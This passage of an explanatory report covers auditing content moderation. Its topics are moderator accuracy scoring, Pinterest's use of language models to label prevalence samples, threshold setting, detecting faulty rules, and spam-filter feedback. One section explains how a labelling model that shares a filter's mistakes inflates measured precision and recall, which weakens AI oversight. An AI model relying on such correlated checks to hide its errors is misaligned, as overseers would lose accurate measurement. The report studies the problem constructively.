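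The site had a target of 95% accuracy and was at about 92% when Newton reported on it. A moderator who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason also lost credit. The target was 98% at a Cognizant site in Tampa, Florida, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and many moderators there apparently couldn't meet it.

With only 55 decisions in the sample, a moderator can make at most two mistakes and still meet a 95% target. Someone whose true accuracy is 97% would miss the target by chance in almost one week out of four, while someone at 92% would meet it in about one week out of six. Pooling the scores of the site's 1,000 moderators gives a much more precise average, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but it can't show which moderators are struggling.

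The auditor's mistakes also affect the moderator's score. If each is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only about 94% of yes-or-no decisions. The moderator would then miss a 95% target despite being accurate enough to meet it.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. One moderator told Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". He explained that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. Audits by Facebook's employees could catch some of these cases, but only in the part of the sample they re-checked.

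The two sides could also disagree because they used different instructions. Besides the public and internal rules, moderators had a 15,000-word document of additional guidance and received updates almost daily. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes after seeing an outdated post at the top of their internal feed.

Moderators could appeal when an auditor marked a decision wrong. This corrects some unfair marks, but it also pushes scores upward, because moderators have no reason to appeal a mistake that the auditor missed. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling. A Facebook spokeswoman said that the accounts Newton had collected didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience.

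TikTok workers have more recently described similar disputes. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former workers in London before August 2025. One former moderator said that quality analysts settle disagreements over posts, and that moderators who score below 90% at least three times in a row go on a performance improvement plan, which he described as a way of dismissing people. He said moderators often dispute their marks, which he considered a waste of everyone's time.

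Requiring three low scores reduces the role of chance but doesn't eliminate it. Gebrekidan doesn't give TikTok's sample sizes, but suppose it scored 55 decisions a week, as in Phoenix. A moderator with a true accuracy of 92% would fall below 90% in about 28% of weeks. The chance of low scores in any particular three weeks in a row is only about 2%, but over a year more than half of such moderators would have at least one run of three.

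The same moderator said that scoring 0.2% higher than a colleague could bring a better rating and a bonus. If two moderators are both about 95% accurate, a company would have to re-check more than 180,000 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 percentage points. At the target of 172 videos an hour that Gebrekidan reports, a moderator would need more than 1,000 hours to make that many decisions.

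## Using language models to label the sample

Some companies now use language models for most of the labelling. These are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text, and often images, and can follow written instructions. At Pinterest, a model labels the daily sample and people check some of its labels. Dobi and colleagues give typical sample sizes of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. When people did all the labelling, Pinterest measured prevalence monthly or quarterly.

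### How Pinterest checks the model

For each policy, Pinterest writes instructions for the model, called a prompt, and policy experts review them. The model receives the prompt with each item's image or video frames, title and other text. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest first tests the model and prompt on a gold set, which is a set of items labelled by experts. Software looks for items unlike those already in the set, so that the experts spend their time labelling new kinds of material. The set deliberately contains many rare and difficult cases, so a model's error rate on it will differ from its error rate on ordinary posts.

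Pinterest also compares the model's prevalence estimate with one based on the majority label of three human reviewers. It starts using the model for a policy only if the model's error rates and the difference between the two estimates are within limits set for that policy.

After launch, people label a random subsample of each day's items. Pinterest keeps testing the model on the newest items in the gold set to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set. Since nothing in that test has changed, a different score points to a technical fault.

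A new model has to pass the gold set too, because models differ a lot. In Dobi and colleagues' latest comparison, the best and worst individual models differed in recall by 18 percentage points in one policy area and about 16 in another. If Pinterest replaced a model that detected 76% of violations with one that detected 94%, measured prevalence would rise by almost a quarter even if users saw the same content.

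Pinterest checks a sudden rise in prevalence by having the model label the same items again and sending experts the violations that most affect the estimate. If the model was wrong, Pinterest corrects the figures for the affected days.

### Why the prompt is tuned against false positives

Besides inflating measured prevalence when violations are rare, false positives hide real changes. The table compares two invented prompts when true prevalence doubles.

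| | Cautious prompt | Broad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Measured prevalence when the truth is 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| Measured prevalence when the truth is 0.2% | 0.21% | 0.69% |
| Measured increase | 62% | 16% |

The broad prompt catches more violations, but its false alarms almost hide the doubling in prevalence. Missed violations distort a trend less. If a model made no false alarms and always missed 20% of violations, its estimates would be too low but would still double when prevalence doubled.

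Pinterest looks for the prompt with the fewest false positives that still has acceptable recall. Tian and colleagues tested a cautious prompt and a more balanced one with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a gold set of adult content. The cautious prompt's recall was 10.3 percentage points lower than a single non-expert reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower. The balanced prompt had 13.5 points higher recall than the reviewer, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher.

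A common summary score would have favoured the wrong prompt. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The balanced prompt's F1 was 3.1 points above the human reviewer's, while the cautious prompt's was 6.8 points below. For measuring rare violations, the cautious prompt is still the better choice.

According to Dobi and colleagues, experts usually find that the model's false positives are posts that come close to breaking the rules. Pinterest still counts these as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

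### Speed, cost and accuracy

Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model made labelling about 15 times faster and cut operating costs by a factor of more than 10. Tian and colleagues report that costs fell by a factor of more than 30, but they compare the model with three reviewers per item. Since three reviews cost about three times as much as one, the two figures are roughly consistent.

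The accuracy figures need more caution. Dobi and colleagues, citing Tian and colleagues, write that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within 0.5%. The numbers match Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. That model's false positive rate was 20 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's.

Accuracy and F1 barely reflect this because about 58% of the items in the gold set were violating, judging by the changes in accuracy, recall and false positive rate. GPT-4.1's 9-point gain in recall therefore offset much of the effect of its false positives. In a random sample of views, where perhaps one in 1,000 is violating, the gain in recall would hardly affect accuracy. GPT-4.1's false positive rate would probably be much lower on ordinary posts, but accuracy and F1 don't show how much lower.

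Newer models do better. The table gives Dobi and colleagues' results for two policy areas, as percentage-point differences from a single non-expert reviewer's results.

| Who labels | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
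| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

In area A, where Pinterest had tuned the prompts to avoid false positives, a majority vote of three model labels produced fewer false positives than a single reviewer but missed more violations. In area B, where experts had not yet reviewed the prompt, the model majority was about as good as one person. In both areas, it found fewer violations than a majority vote of three people, the method Pinterest used before.

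### A comparison with professional moderators

In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable content. The models had to identify videos about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, videos about death, injury or war, and videos for children.

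The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, while professional reviewers scored 0.98. The reviewers cost $974 and the models between $25 and $459. One of the two best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, cost $28, or about two cents a video.

Gemini 2.0 Flash found 98% of the risky videos and the reviewers found 97%, but only 84% of the videos it flagged were risky, compared with 98% for the reviewers. Given the mix of risky and safe videos, the model must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe ones, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2%. A model with that many false alarms would be useless for measuring rare violations, even if it found all of them.

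The comparison probably favours the human reviewers. A senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions, and may have been reluctant to overrule them. The models were scored against the reviewers' labels. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the test is a poor guide to how current models would do.

Some of the mistakes matter more for auditing than the scores do, because all six models made them and a vote among the models would not have corrected them. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and all six failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry costume. Human reviewers make mistakes too. One didn't count a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent content, while all six models did.

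### Meta's change of method

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content and that its next reports would reflect this. In the overview of the following report, which covers the first half of 2026, Meta doesn't say whether a model labelled any of the samples, how people checked the model's labels, or whether the new figures can be compared with the old ones. Its general explanation of prevalence, last updated in March 2025, still describes people labelling the samples.

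Such details matter because changes in reviewer training have repeatedly shifted Meta's figures, including those for violent and graphic content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Replacing people with a model could cause a larger shift than retraining them. To keep its figures comparable, Meta could have people and the model label the same samples for a quarter or two and publish both estimates.

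Meta reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If people labelled the samples, this is good evidence that users saw less nudity. If a model similar to the enforcement models labelled them, part of the fall could be due to nudity that both missed.

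### When the filter and its auditor make the same mistakes

An audit finds a filter's mistake only if whoever labels the item gets it right. The platform in the first section removed 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly, and missed 3,900 violations. Suppose a labelling model makes the same mistake on two-thirds of the wrongful removals and 80% of the missed violations, and labels everything else correctly. It would confirm 9,700 removals and find 780 of the missed violations. Measured precision would be 97% instead of 91%, and measured recall would be about 93% instead of 70%.

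The problem can get worse as the filter improves. Suppose violations get 0.10% of views, and the labelling model recognises four-fifths of them. The platform then installs a filter based on a similar model, which removes three-quarters of the violations that both models recognise and none of the others.

| Share of views | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations the models recognise | 0.08% | 0.02% | −75% |
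| Violations they miss | 0.02% | 0.02% | none |
| True prevalence | 0.10% | 0.04% | −60% |
| Prevalence corrected for 80% recall | 0.10% | 0.025% | −75% |

The correction stops working after the change because the new filter removes violations that the labelling model can recognise, which lowers that model's recall on the remaining ones from 80% to 50%. The platform therefore has to measure the labelling model's recall again whenever it changes the filter, even if the model stays the same.

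Other tasks provide some evidence of how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions that were harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%.

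These percentages don't carry over directly to moderation. If the only labels are "violating" and "not violating", two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same item. But Kim and colleagues also tested using one model, the judge, to supply the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge got scores that were too high, especially if they came from the judge's company, while more accurate models got scores that were too low. A platform that used its best model to audit a weaker filter could expect a similar bias in the filter's favour.

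One reply to this objection is to use different models for filtering and auditing. At Pinterest, the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, and its labels never lead to a removal.

Using separate models helps, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing them from different companies isn't enough. After accounting for accuracy and other traits, they found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in one set of questions, and 7 points more often in the other. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that harder questions explain little of it.

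Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model for scoring work against written criteria. Some of these "errors" may be cases on which the human raters disagreed. Still, this kind of scoring is close to labelling content under a policy.

### How many human labels are needed

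Having people check only the items on which two models disagree saves work and is a good way to find mistakes that one model makes alone. People can find the mistakes that both models make only if they also check items on which the models agree.

Suppose the filter and the labelling model both miss a kind of violation that gets a share q of all views. For a 95% chance of finding at least one example, people need to label about 3/q randomly drawn views. One example could be an isolated mistake, so a platform may want at least three before it looks for a pattern. For the same chance of finding three, people need to label about 6.3/q views. The figures in the table apply only if people recognise the violation when they see it.

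| Views affected by the shared mistake | Labels to find at least one | Labels to find at least three | Labels to measure the share within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | 15,700 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 960,000 |

Dobi and colleagues don't give the size of Pinterest's daily human subsample. If it were 250 labels a day, reviewers would need a month to be reasonably sure of finding one example of a mistake that affects one view in 2,500, and about nine weeks to be reasonably sure of finding three.

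If people wrongly label 0.1% of legitimate items as violations, the 7,500 labels in the middle row would include seven or eight false alarms along with about three real misses. Experts would then have to judge about ten disagreements between people and the model, which is a manageable amount of extra work.

Shared mistakes about removals are much easier to find. In the earlier example, 6% of removals were wrong but confirmed by the labelling model. People would need to check only about 50 removals to have a 95% chance of finding such a mistake, and about 1,500 to estimate the share to within 20% of its true value.

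Pinterest draws the human subsample by the same random procedure as the main sample, so it can estimate the model's error rates without bias. But that procedure favours items with high risk scores, and a violation that the enforcement models don't detect will probably have a low score. Suppose the average view is of an item with a score of 0.20, and the violations that everyone misses score 0.05. Those violations would appear in the sample only a quarter as often as they do in views. For a mistake that affects one view in 2,500, people would need to label about 30,000 items instead of 7,500 to find one example, which would take four months at 250 a day.

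A platform could avoid this delay by drawing part of the human subsample by views alone, ignoring the risk scores. The extra labels needn't add much to the cost of the audit. If three human reviews of an item cost 30 times as much as a model's label, having three people check 250 items a day would add 15% to the cost of 50,000 model labels.

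## Setting thresholds and catching failures after a change

A company can use labelled samples to decide which posts its software may remove without human review. The company measures how often labelled posts at each classifier score break the rules, then sets the removal threshold so that mistaken removals stay within a chosen limit.

The platform in the first section removes 10,000 of its million daily posts. In this example, auditors label 500 posts from each of four high score bands and 4,000 from all the posts that score lower. The last three columns show the result of removing every post in that row's band or a higher one.

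| Score | Posts | Violating in the sample | Estimated violations | Posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 6,000 | 490 of 500 (98%) | 5,880 | 6,000 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 2,000 | 450 of 500 (90%) | 1,800 | 8,000 | 96% | 59% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 2,000 | 355 of 500 (71%) | 1,420 | 10,000 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.60–0.80 | 4,000 | 175 of 500 (35%) | 1,400 | 14,000 | 75% | 81% |
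| Below 0.60 | 986,000 | 10 of 4,000 (0.25%) | 2,465 | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 100% |

If the platform wants at least 90% of its removals to be correct, it can set the threshold at 0.80. If it wants 95%, it has to raise the threshold to 0.90, and recall falls from 70% to 59%.

A platform can meet a precision target for all its removals combined while wrongly removing many posts in one score range. With the threshold at 0.80, overall precision is 91%, but 29% of the posts scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 are legitimate. The platform meets its target only because it also removes thousands of obvious violations.

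The platform could instead ask whether each band is worth removing. If it considers a wrongful removal k times as bad as a missed violation, it should remove a post only when the chance of a violation is above

k/(k + 1).

For k = 2 this is 67%, so the platform would remove posts scoring between 0.80 and 0.90, because 71% of them are violations. For k = 3 it is 75%, so the platform would leave them up.

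The score can't replace the labels in this calculation, even though it looks like a probability. In the example, only 35% of posts scoring between 0.60 and 0.80 break the rules.

The estimated precision of 96% at a threshold of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the true figure could be just under 95%. The platform should also check its chosen threshold on a fresh sample, because if it tries many thresholds on the same labels, the one that looks best may do so only by chance.

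Many companies use more than one threshold. The platform could remove posts scoring above 0.90 automatically and send those between 0.60 and 0.90 to moderators. Moderators would then review 6,000 posts a day, which would take 100 hours at one minute each, and nearly half of those posts would be violations. Facebook described this kind of division in 2021, when it promised that people would review content if its software was less sure (Clegg, *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations*). By 2025 Meta was also using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule, Engadget reported. No moderator sees those posts, so auditors need to sample them as well.

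A threshold for sending items to human reviewers can be much lower than one for acting on them automatically, because reviewers can correct the false alarms. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives an example from an older model for spotting damaging edits on English Wikipedia. At a threshold of 0.148, volunteers would find about 91% of the damaging edits by checking about 26% of all edits.

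### ClueBot NG's limit on false positives

The program ClueBot NG automatically reverts vandalism on Wikipedia. Its operators choose a maximum false positive rate for constructive edits. Software then calculates the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page listed the limit as 0.1% in June 2024, down from 0.25%.

The lower limit reduced the share of vandalism caught from about 55% to about 40%. The table applies both settings to 100,000 edits, assuming 5,000 are vandalism.

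| | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism caught | 2,750 | 2,000 |
| Constructive edits wrongly reverted | 238 | 95 |
| Precision | 92% | 95% |

The change spares 143 constructive edits and lets through 750 more acts of vandalism. The operators' choice is easy to defend because volunteers can still revert the vandalism, while a newcomer whose first edit is removed may not come back.

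A limit on the false positive rate gives constructive editors the same protection however much vandalism there is, but it doesn't keep precision constant. If vandalism fell from 5,000 edits to 1,000, the program would still wrongly revert about 99 constructive edits while catching only 400 bad ones, so about a fifth of its reverts would be mistakes. An operator wanting to keep precision at 95% would have to raise the threshold whenever vandalism became rarer.

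The operators calculate the threshold from randomly sampled edits that at least two people have reviewed and that are kept out of the training data. Their conclusion that false positives "will not exceed the given rate" is too strong. If the test set contained 20,000 constructive edits, a limit of 0.1% would allow 20 mistakes, and observing 20 mistakes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.06% to 0.15%.

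In practice the program makes fewer mistakes than its limit allows, because simple rules cancel some reverts afterwards. For example, it does not revert edits by experienced users with few warnings.

Complaints would be a poor way to check for false positives. During a trial of ClueBot NG in November 2010, recorded in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, one editor found the procedure for reporting a false positive so daunting that they ignored it. They suspected most people would do the same and suggested surveying the bot's reverts by hand.

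Wikimedia's newer tool, Automoderator, lets each Wikipedia community choose its own threshold. Turkish Wikipedia's is about 0.985, according to Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation. MediaWiki's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* advises communities to start with a cautious setting and relax it gradually as they become comfortable with the tool.

### Meta's tests before a launch

Clegg wrote that in 2021 Facebook typically let software remove a type of content once the software was "at least as accurate" as content reviewers. In March 2026 Meta described a stricter test for its newer AI systems. Meta compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and lets the AI systems take the lead only after they have consistently done better than the existing systems in every test.

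Meta reported that in early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

In the score table, lowering the threshold always catches more violations but makes a larger share of removals wrong, so a system can improve on one measure just by changing its threshold. A system that does better than the reviewers on both measures must be better at telling violations from legitimate posts, provided that Meta tested the system and the reviewers on the same material and labelled it correctly.

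In November 2026, Meta reported a much smaller reduction in mistakes, 13%, and its systems found only 10% more violations than humans did, according to Dupré. Solicitation may have been one of the areas where AI did best, so the results there are a poor guide to other areas.

An average can also hide groups of users for whom the software is worse. Meta's staff complained that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. Suppose mistakes doubled in languages that account for 5% of decisions and fell by 19% in all the others. If both groups started with the same error rate, mistakes would fall by 13% overall. To detect the increase, Meta would have to test each language separately. That would take a lot of labelling, because Meta says its systems cover the languages of 98% of people online.

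Software with a lower error rate than human reviewers can still make more mistakes if it makes more decisions. Reviewers who get 5% of 100,000 decisions wrong make 5,000 mistakes, while software that gets 4% of 300,000 decisions wrong makes 12,000.

### What happened when Meta removed less

In January 2025 Meta relaxed some of its rules and limited its active searches to the most serious violations. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By the next quarter they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the worldwide reduction at more than 90% by the third quarter.

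Removals fell as well. Spam removals halved, fake account removals fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion, and Facebook took action against less hateful content at the start of 2025 than in any quarter since 2018.

Raising the threshold for removing content reduces wrongful removals but increases missed violations. If the platform in the score table raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, wrongful removals would fall 87%, from 900 a day to 120, while missed violations would rise 83%, from 3,865 to 7,085.

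Judging whether something similar happened at Meta requires looking at prevalence, which stayed about level in most areas. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines figures from several of Meta's reports.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
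| Second of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly reviewer training and procedures |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's own explanation for the second quarter is good evidence that trying to remove fewer legitimate posts let people see a larger number of violent ones. Measured prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, but some of that came from changes in how auditors labelled the sample, so the size of the actual increase is unclear.

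At the end of 2025, the prevalence of violent content fell by about a fifth after Meta adjusted its detection. Meta reports that its rate of mistakes stayed about the same, apart from one brief fault. So Meta could have made fewer mistakes without allowing all of the added violent content.

The fact that prevalence stayed level elsewhere is weaker evidence that the change did no harm, because Meta had also relaxed its rules on hateful content. The early figures on mistakes cover only the United States, while the prevalence estimates are worldwide.

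Fewer removals also cannot easily explain the whole 75% reduction in mistakes. If American removals had halved, as Facebook's spam removals did worldwide, the share of removals that were wrong would also have had to halve. Meta could settle the question by publishing the number of removals and their precision in the United States before and after the change.

### When a single rule goes wrong

A threshold that worked in last month's sample can't protect users from a faulty rule added today. In February 2026, Microsoft updated a rule for recognising dangerous links, and Exchange Online began to quarantine legitimate business mail as phishing. The problem lasted about seven and a half days, from 5 to 12 February, according to Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

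Customers could do little about it because the service treated the messages as high confidence phishing, which overrides most of administrators' lists of trusted senders. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that by 10 February, Microsoft had also found a fault in the process for unblocking the messages and had to fix it before releasing them. Microsoft eventually delivered the quarantined mail but didn't disclose how many customers the fault had affected.

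Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* lists similar incidents from 2025. In March, anti-spam systems quarantined legitimate mail. In May, a machine learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam. In September, a detection system wrongly flagged web addresses that contained other addresses, and people couldn't open the links in their email or in Microsoft Teams, according to Cybersecurity News.

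On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's consumer mail service began rejecting some legitimate messages to Outlook and Hotmail addresses. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that most came from domains without a DMARC record, which tells receiving servers how to treat mail that fails sender checks. Microsoft requires this record only from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day, and many affected senders were far smaller. The cause is unconfirmed and may be a policy change, a fault or both.

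Mistaken rejections are harder to correct than mistaken quarantines. Microsoft could release the messages it quarantined in February, but a rejected message goes back to its sender. A panel like Hotmail's also wouldn't detect mistaken rejections.

### Why a random audit can miss the fault

Suppose auditors check 500 randomly chosen removals a day and normally find that 45 of them (9%) were wrong. Then engineers release a rule that is always wrong and accounts for 1% of removals. About five of the 500 sampled removals now come from that rule. The other 495 still contain about 45 mistakes, so the expected total rises only to about 50.

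Chance alone makes the daily count vary between about 32 and 58. If the company raised an alarm at 58 or more, it would get a false alarm about one day in 40 and would catch the bad rule on only about one day in eight. Pooling the labels from about 16 days would give it an 80% chance of noticing the rise, but that is twice as long as the Exchange Online incident lasted.

On a large platform, a fault that size does a lot of damage before it is caught. Facebook removed roughly four million items a day in the third quarter of 2025. If a faulty rule caused 1% of those removals, it would wrongly remove about 40,000 items a day, or 640,000 in 16 days.

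A larger fault is easy to notice within the company but can still barely change its published figures. In late 2025 a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. If wrongful removals doubled in the example above, auditors would expect to find about 83 mistakes in the day's sample instead of 45, far outside the normal range. But if the bug lasted two days, it would raise the quarter's total mistakes by only about 2%.

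Outsiders know about that bug because Meta disclosed it, but Meta didn't say how long it lasted or how many items it affected. Facebook and Instagram made about 570,000 wrongful removals a day in the previous quarter. At that rate, each day of doubled mistakes would have added another 570,000.

### Sampling by rule and by release

The 500 labels already contain strong evidence of the bad rule, if the company records which rule caused each removal. A rule that is wrong 9% of the time would be wrong in all five sampled cases about once in 170,000 tries. Auditors who grouped their labels by rule would probably find the fault on the first day, even though the total looked normal.

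A random sample contains too few cases from rules that cause fewer removals, so the company has to sample each new or changed rule separately. It could check 20 removals by each rule and investigate if six or more are wrong. This would catch about 98% of rules that are wrong half the time and falsely flag less than 1% of ordinary rules.

A rule under investigation can be narrowed instead of abandoned. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted automated traffic, examined what one of its rules had caught and found that most of the attacks came from a few abusive networks. After it limited the rule to those networks, the false positive rate fell to one in a million.

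Companies can also find faults before a release affects anyone. They can run the new version of a filter alongside the old one without letting the new one act, and have auditors label only the items the two versions treat differently. If the new version would remove about 10,000 posts, including 100 that the old one leaves up, and all 100 are legitimate, a sample of 50 from those 100 will make the fault obvious. A random sample of 500 from all the removals would include only about five of them.

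Wikipedia requires something similar for edit filters, which are rules that volunteers write to stop unwanted edits. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes, quotes guidance that, except in emergencies, a new filter should only record the edits it matches until people have checked a good number of them. If more than a very small percentage are false positives, the filter usually shouldn't block edits.

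A mail service can also test a new rule on old mail that it knows to be legitimate. If the rule wrongly matches one message in 10,000, the service would need to test about 30,000 messages, by the 3/n rule, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. For a rule about links, the service could test only the link addresses, so nobody would need to read the messages.

Waiting during a phishing campaign can let more phishing messages through. A staged rollout is a compromise in which the company first applies the rule to a small random share of users, then expands it if the results look good. If a faulty rule would have quarantined a million legitimate messages in a day, starting with 1% of mailboxes would reduce that to about 10,000. The remaining 99% also provide a comparison, because an unusual wave of spam should reach both groups.

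Volume alarms require no labels. Software counts how often each rule acts and alerts an engineer when the number changes sharply. An alarm on total removals would be nearly useless for the rule in the example, which causes only 1% of them. But an alarm on the rule itself would sound at once if its removals suddenly rose from the usual 20 posts a day to 100. The alarm doesn't show whether the rule is faulty or is correctly removing posts during an attack, so someone still has to label a few of the removals.

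Once people find a fault, they need a way to stop it. Any Wikipedia administrator can switch off ClueBot NG by editing a page. Microsoft's trouble with unblocking messages suggests that companies should test how to undo a rule's decisions as well as how to switch the rule off.

Some mistakes affect too few items for these methods to catch reliably. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 Meta's platforms restricted Brazilian President Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a US Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. A random audit treats a candidate's page like any other removal, so the page will almost certainly not be in the sample. To avoid such mistakes, a platform could have a person check every restriction on certain kinds of account before it takes effect.

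### Pinterest's minimum detectable change

An audit can reliably detect only changes above a certain size. Dobi and colleagues calculate this minimum detectable change for Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates. They average the estimates over seven days to reduce random variation, then compare one week with another. The minimum is the smallest real change that this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

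If each daily estimate has a standard error of σ, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of σ√(2/7). The real change has to be about 2.8 times that, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Since the daily margin of error h is 1.96σ, the minimum detectable change as a share of prevalence θ is

(2.8/1.96) × √(2/7) × h/θ ≈ 0.76 × h/θ.

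For example, if daily prevalence is 0.100% with a margin of 0.008 percentage points, h/θ is 8% and the minimum detectable change is about 6%. Daily sampling would probably detect a rise to 0.106% but miss a rise to 0.102%.

Dobi and colleagues give typical values for three policy areas: 6.0% with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% with 100,000, and 5.0% with 10,000. The area with the fewest labels has the most sensitive measurement because the areas also differ in how common violations are and how well the risk score finds them.

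Pinterest's software alerts the person on duty when the week-to-week change in prevalence exceeds the minimum detectable change. With this trigger, the alarm has less than an 80% chance of catching a change of that size. If the real change is exactly 6%, random error will push the measured change below 6% about half the time, and no alert will be sent. The real change would have to be about 7.8% for an 80% chance of an alert. In return, random variation alone would trigger an alert in only about one comparison in 200.

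These figures are a best case because they are calculated as if each day's error were independent of the next. In practice, errors can last several days, for example if the labelling model mislabels a popular new kind of post. Dobi and colleagues therefore check the calculation against how much past estimates varied. They find that in many policy areas, daily changes come less from sampling error than from labelling problems and shifts in what people post, and adding more labels doesn't by itself help with either.

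For the audit of 500 removals a day, which has a daily margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, the same formula gives a minimum detectable change between two weeks of about 1.9 points. The bad rule raises the share of wrongful removals by only 0.9 points, so a weekly comparison would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 2,200 labels a day, whereas grouping the existing 500 by rule takes almost no extra work.

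A prevalence alarm can miss wrongful removals, so removals need separate checks. If a bug removed legitimate posts that would have had 1% of all legitimate views, prevalence would rise only from 0.100% to 0.101%. That increase is far below Pinterest's minimum detectable change.

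## How user reports feed back into spam filters

Between audits, a spam filter learns largely from its users. The filter sorts incoming mail into the inbox and the spam folder. Users click "report spam" on some messages in the inbox and "not spam" on a few in the spam folder, and engineers use these clicks to retrain the filter. Each version therefore determines which messages users see and can judge to train the next one.

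*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used user reports in 2007. Gmail kept running counts of the spam and good mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, and calculated the source's reputation from those counts. It immediately labelled mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam. It also used the reports to train software that inferred new filtering rules.

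The reputation counts included the filter's own verdicts as well as users' clicks. Each time the filter junked a sender's mail, it lowered the sender's reputation and became more likely to junk the next message, a cycle that only users' objections could break.

### Junked mail that nobody checks

Users report only mistakes, so engineers have to guess which of the other messages the filter sorted correctly. The simplest guess is that it sorted all of them correctly. Taylor and colleagues explain how this fails when a new kind of spam arrives. If 10,000 people receive it and 300 report it, a filter trained this way will learn from 300 examples that the message is spam and from 9,700 that it is good.

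They consider the problem worse for mail sent to the spam folder, because many users hardly ever look there. Users who never look can't know whether the filter was right, yet the same paper cites how rarely users feel the need to check the folder as evidence that Gmail's filter is precise.

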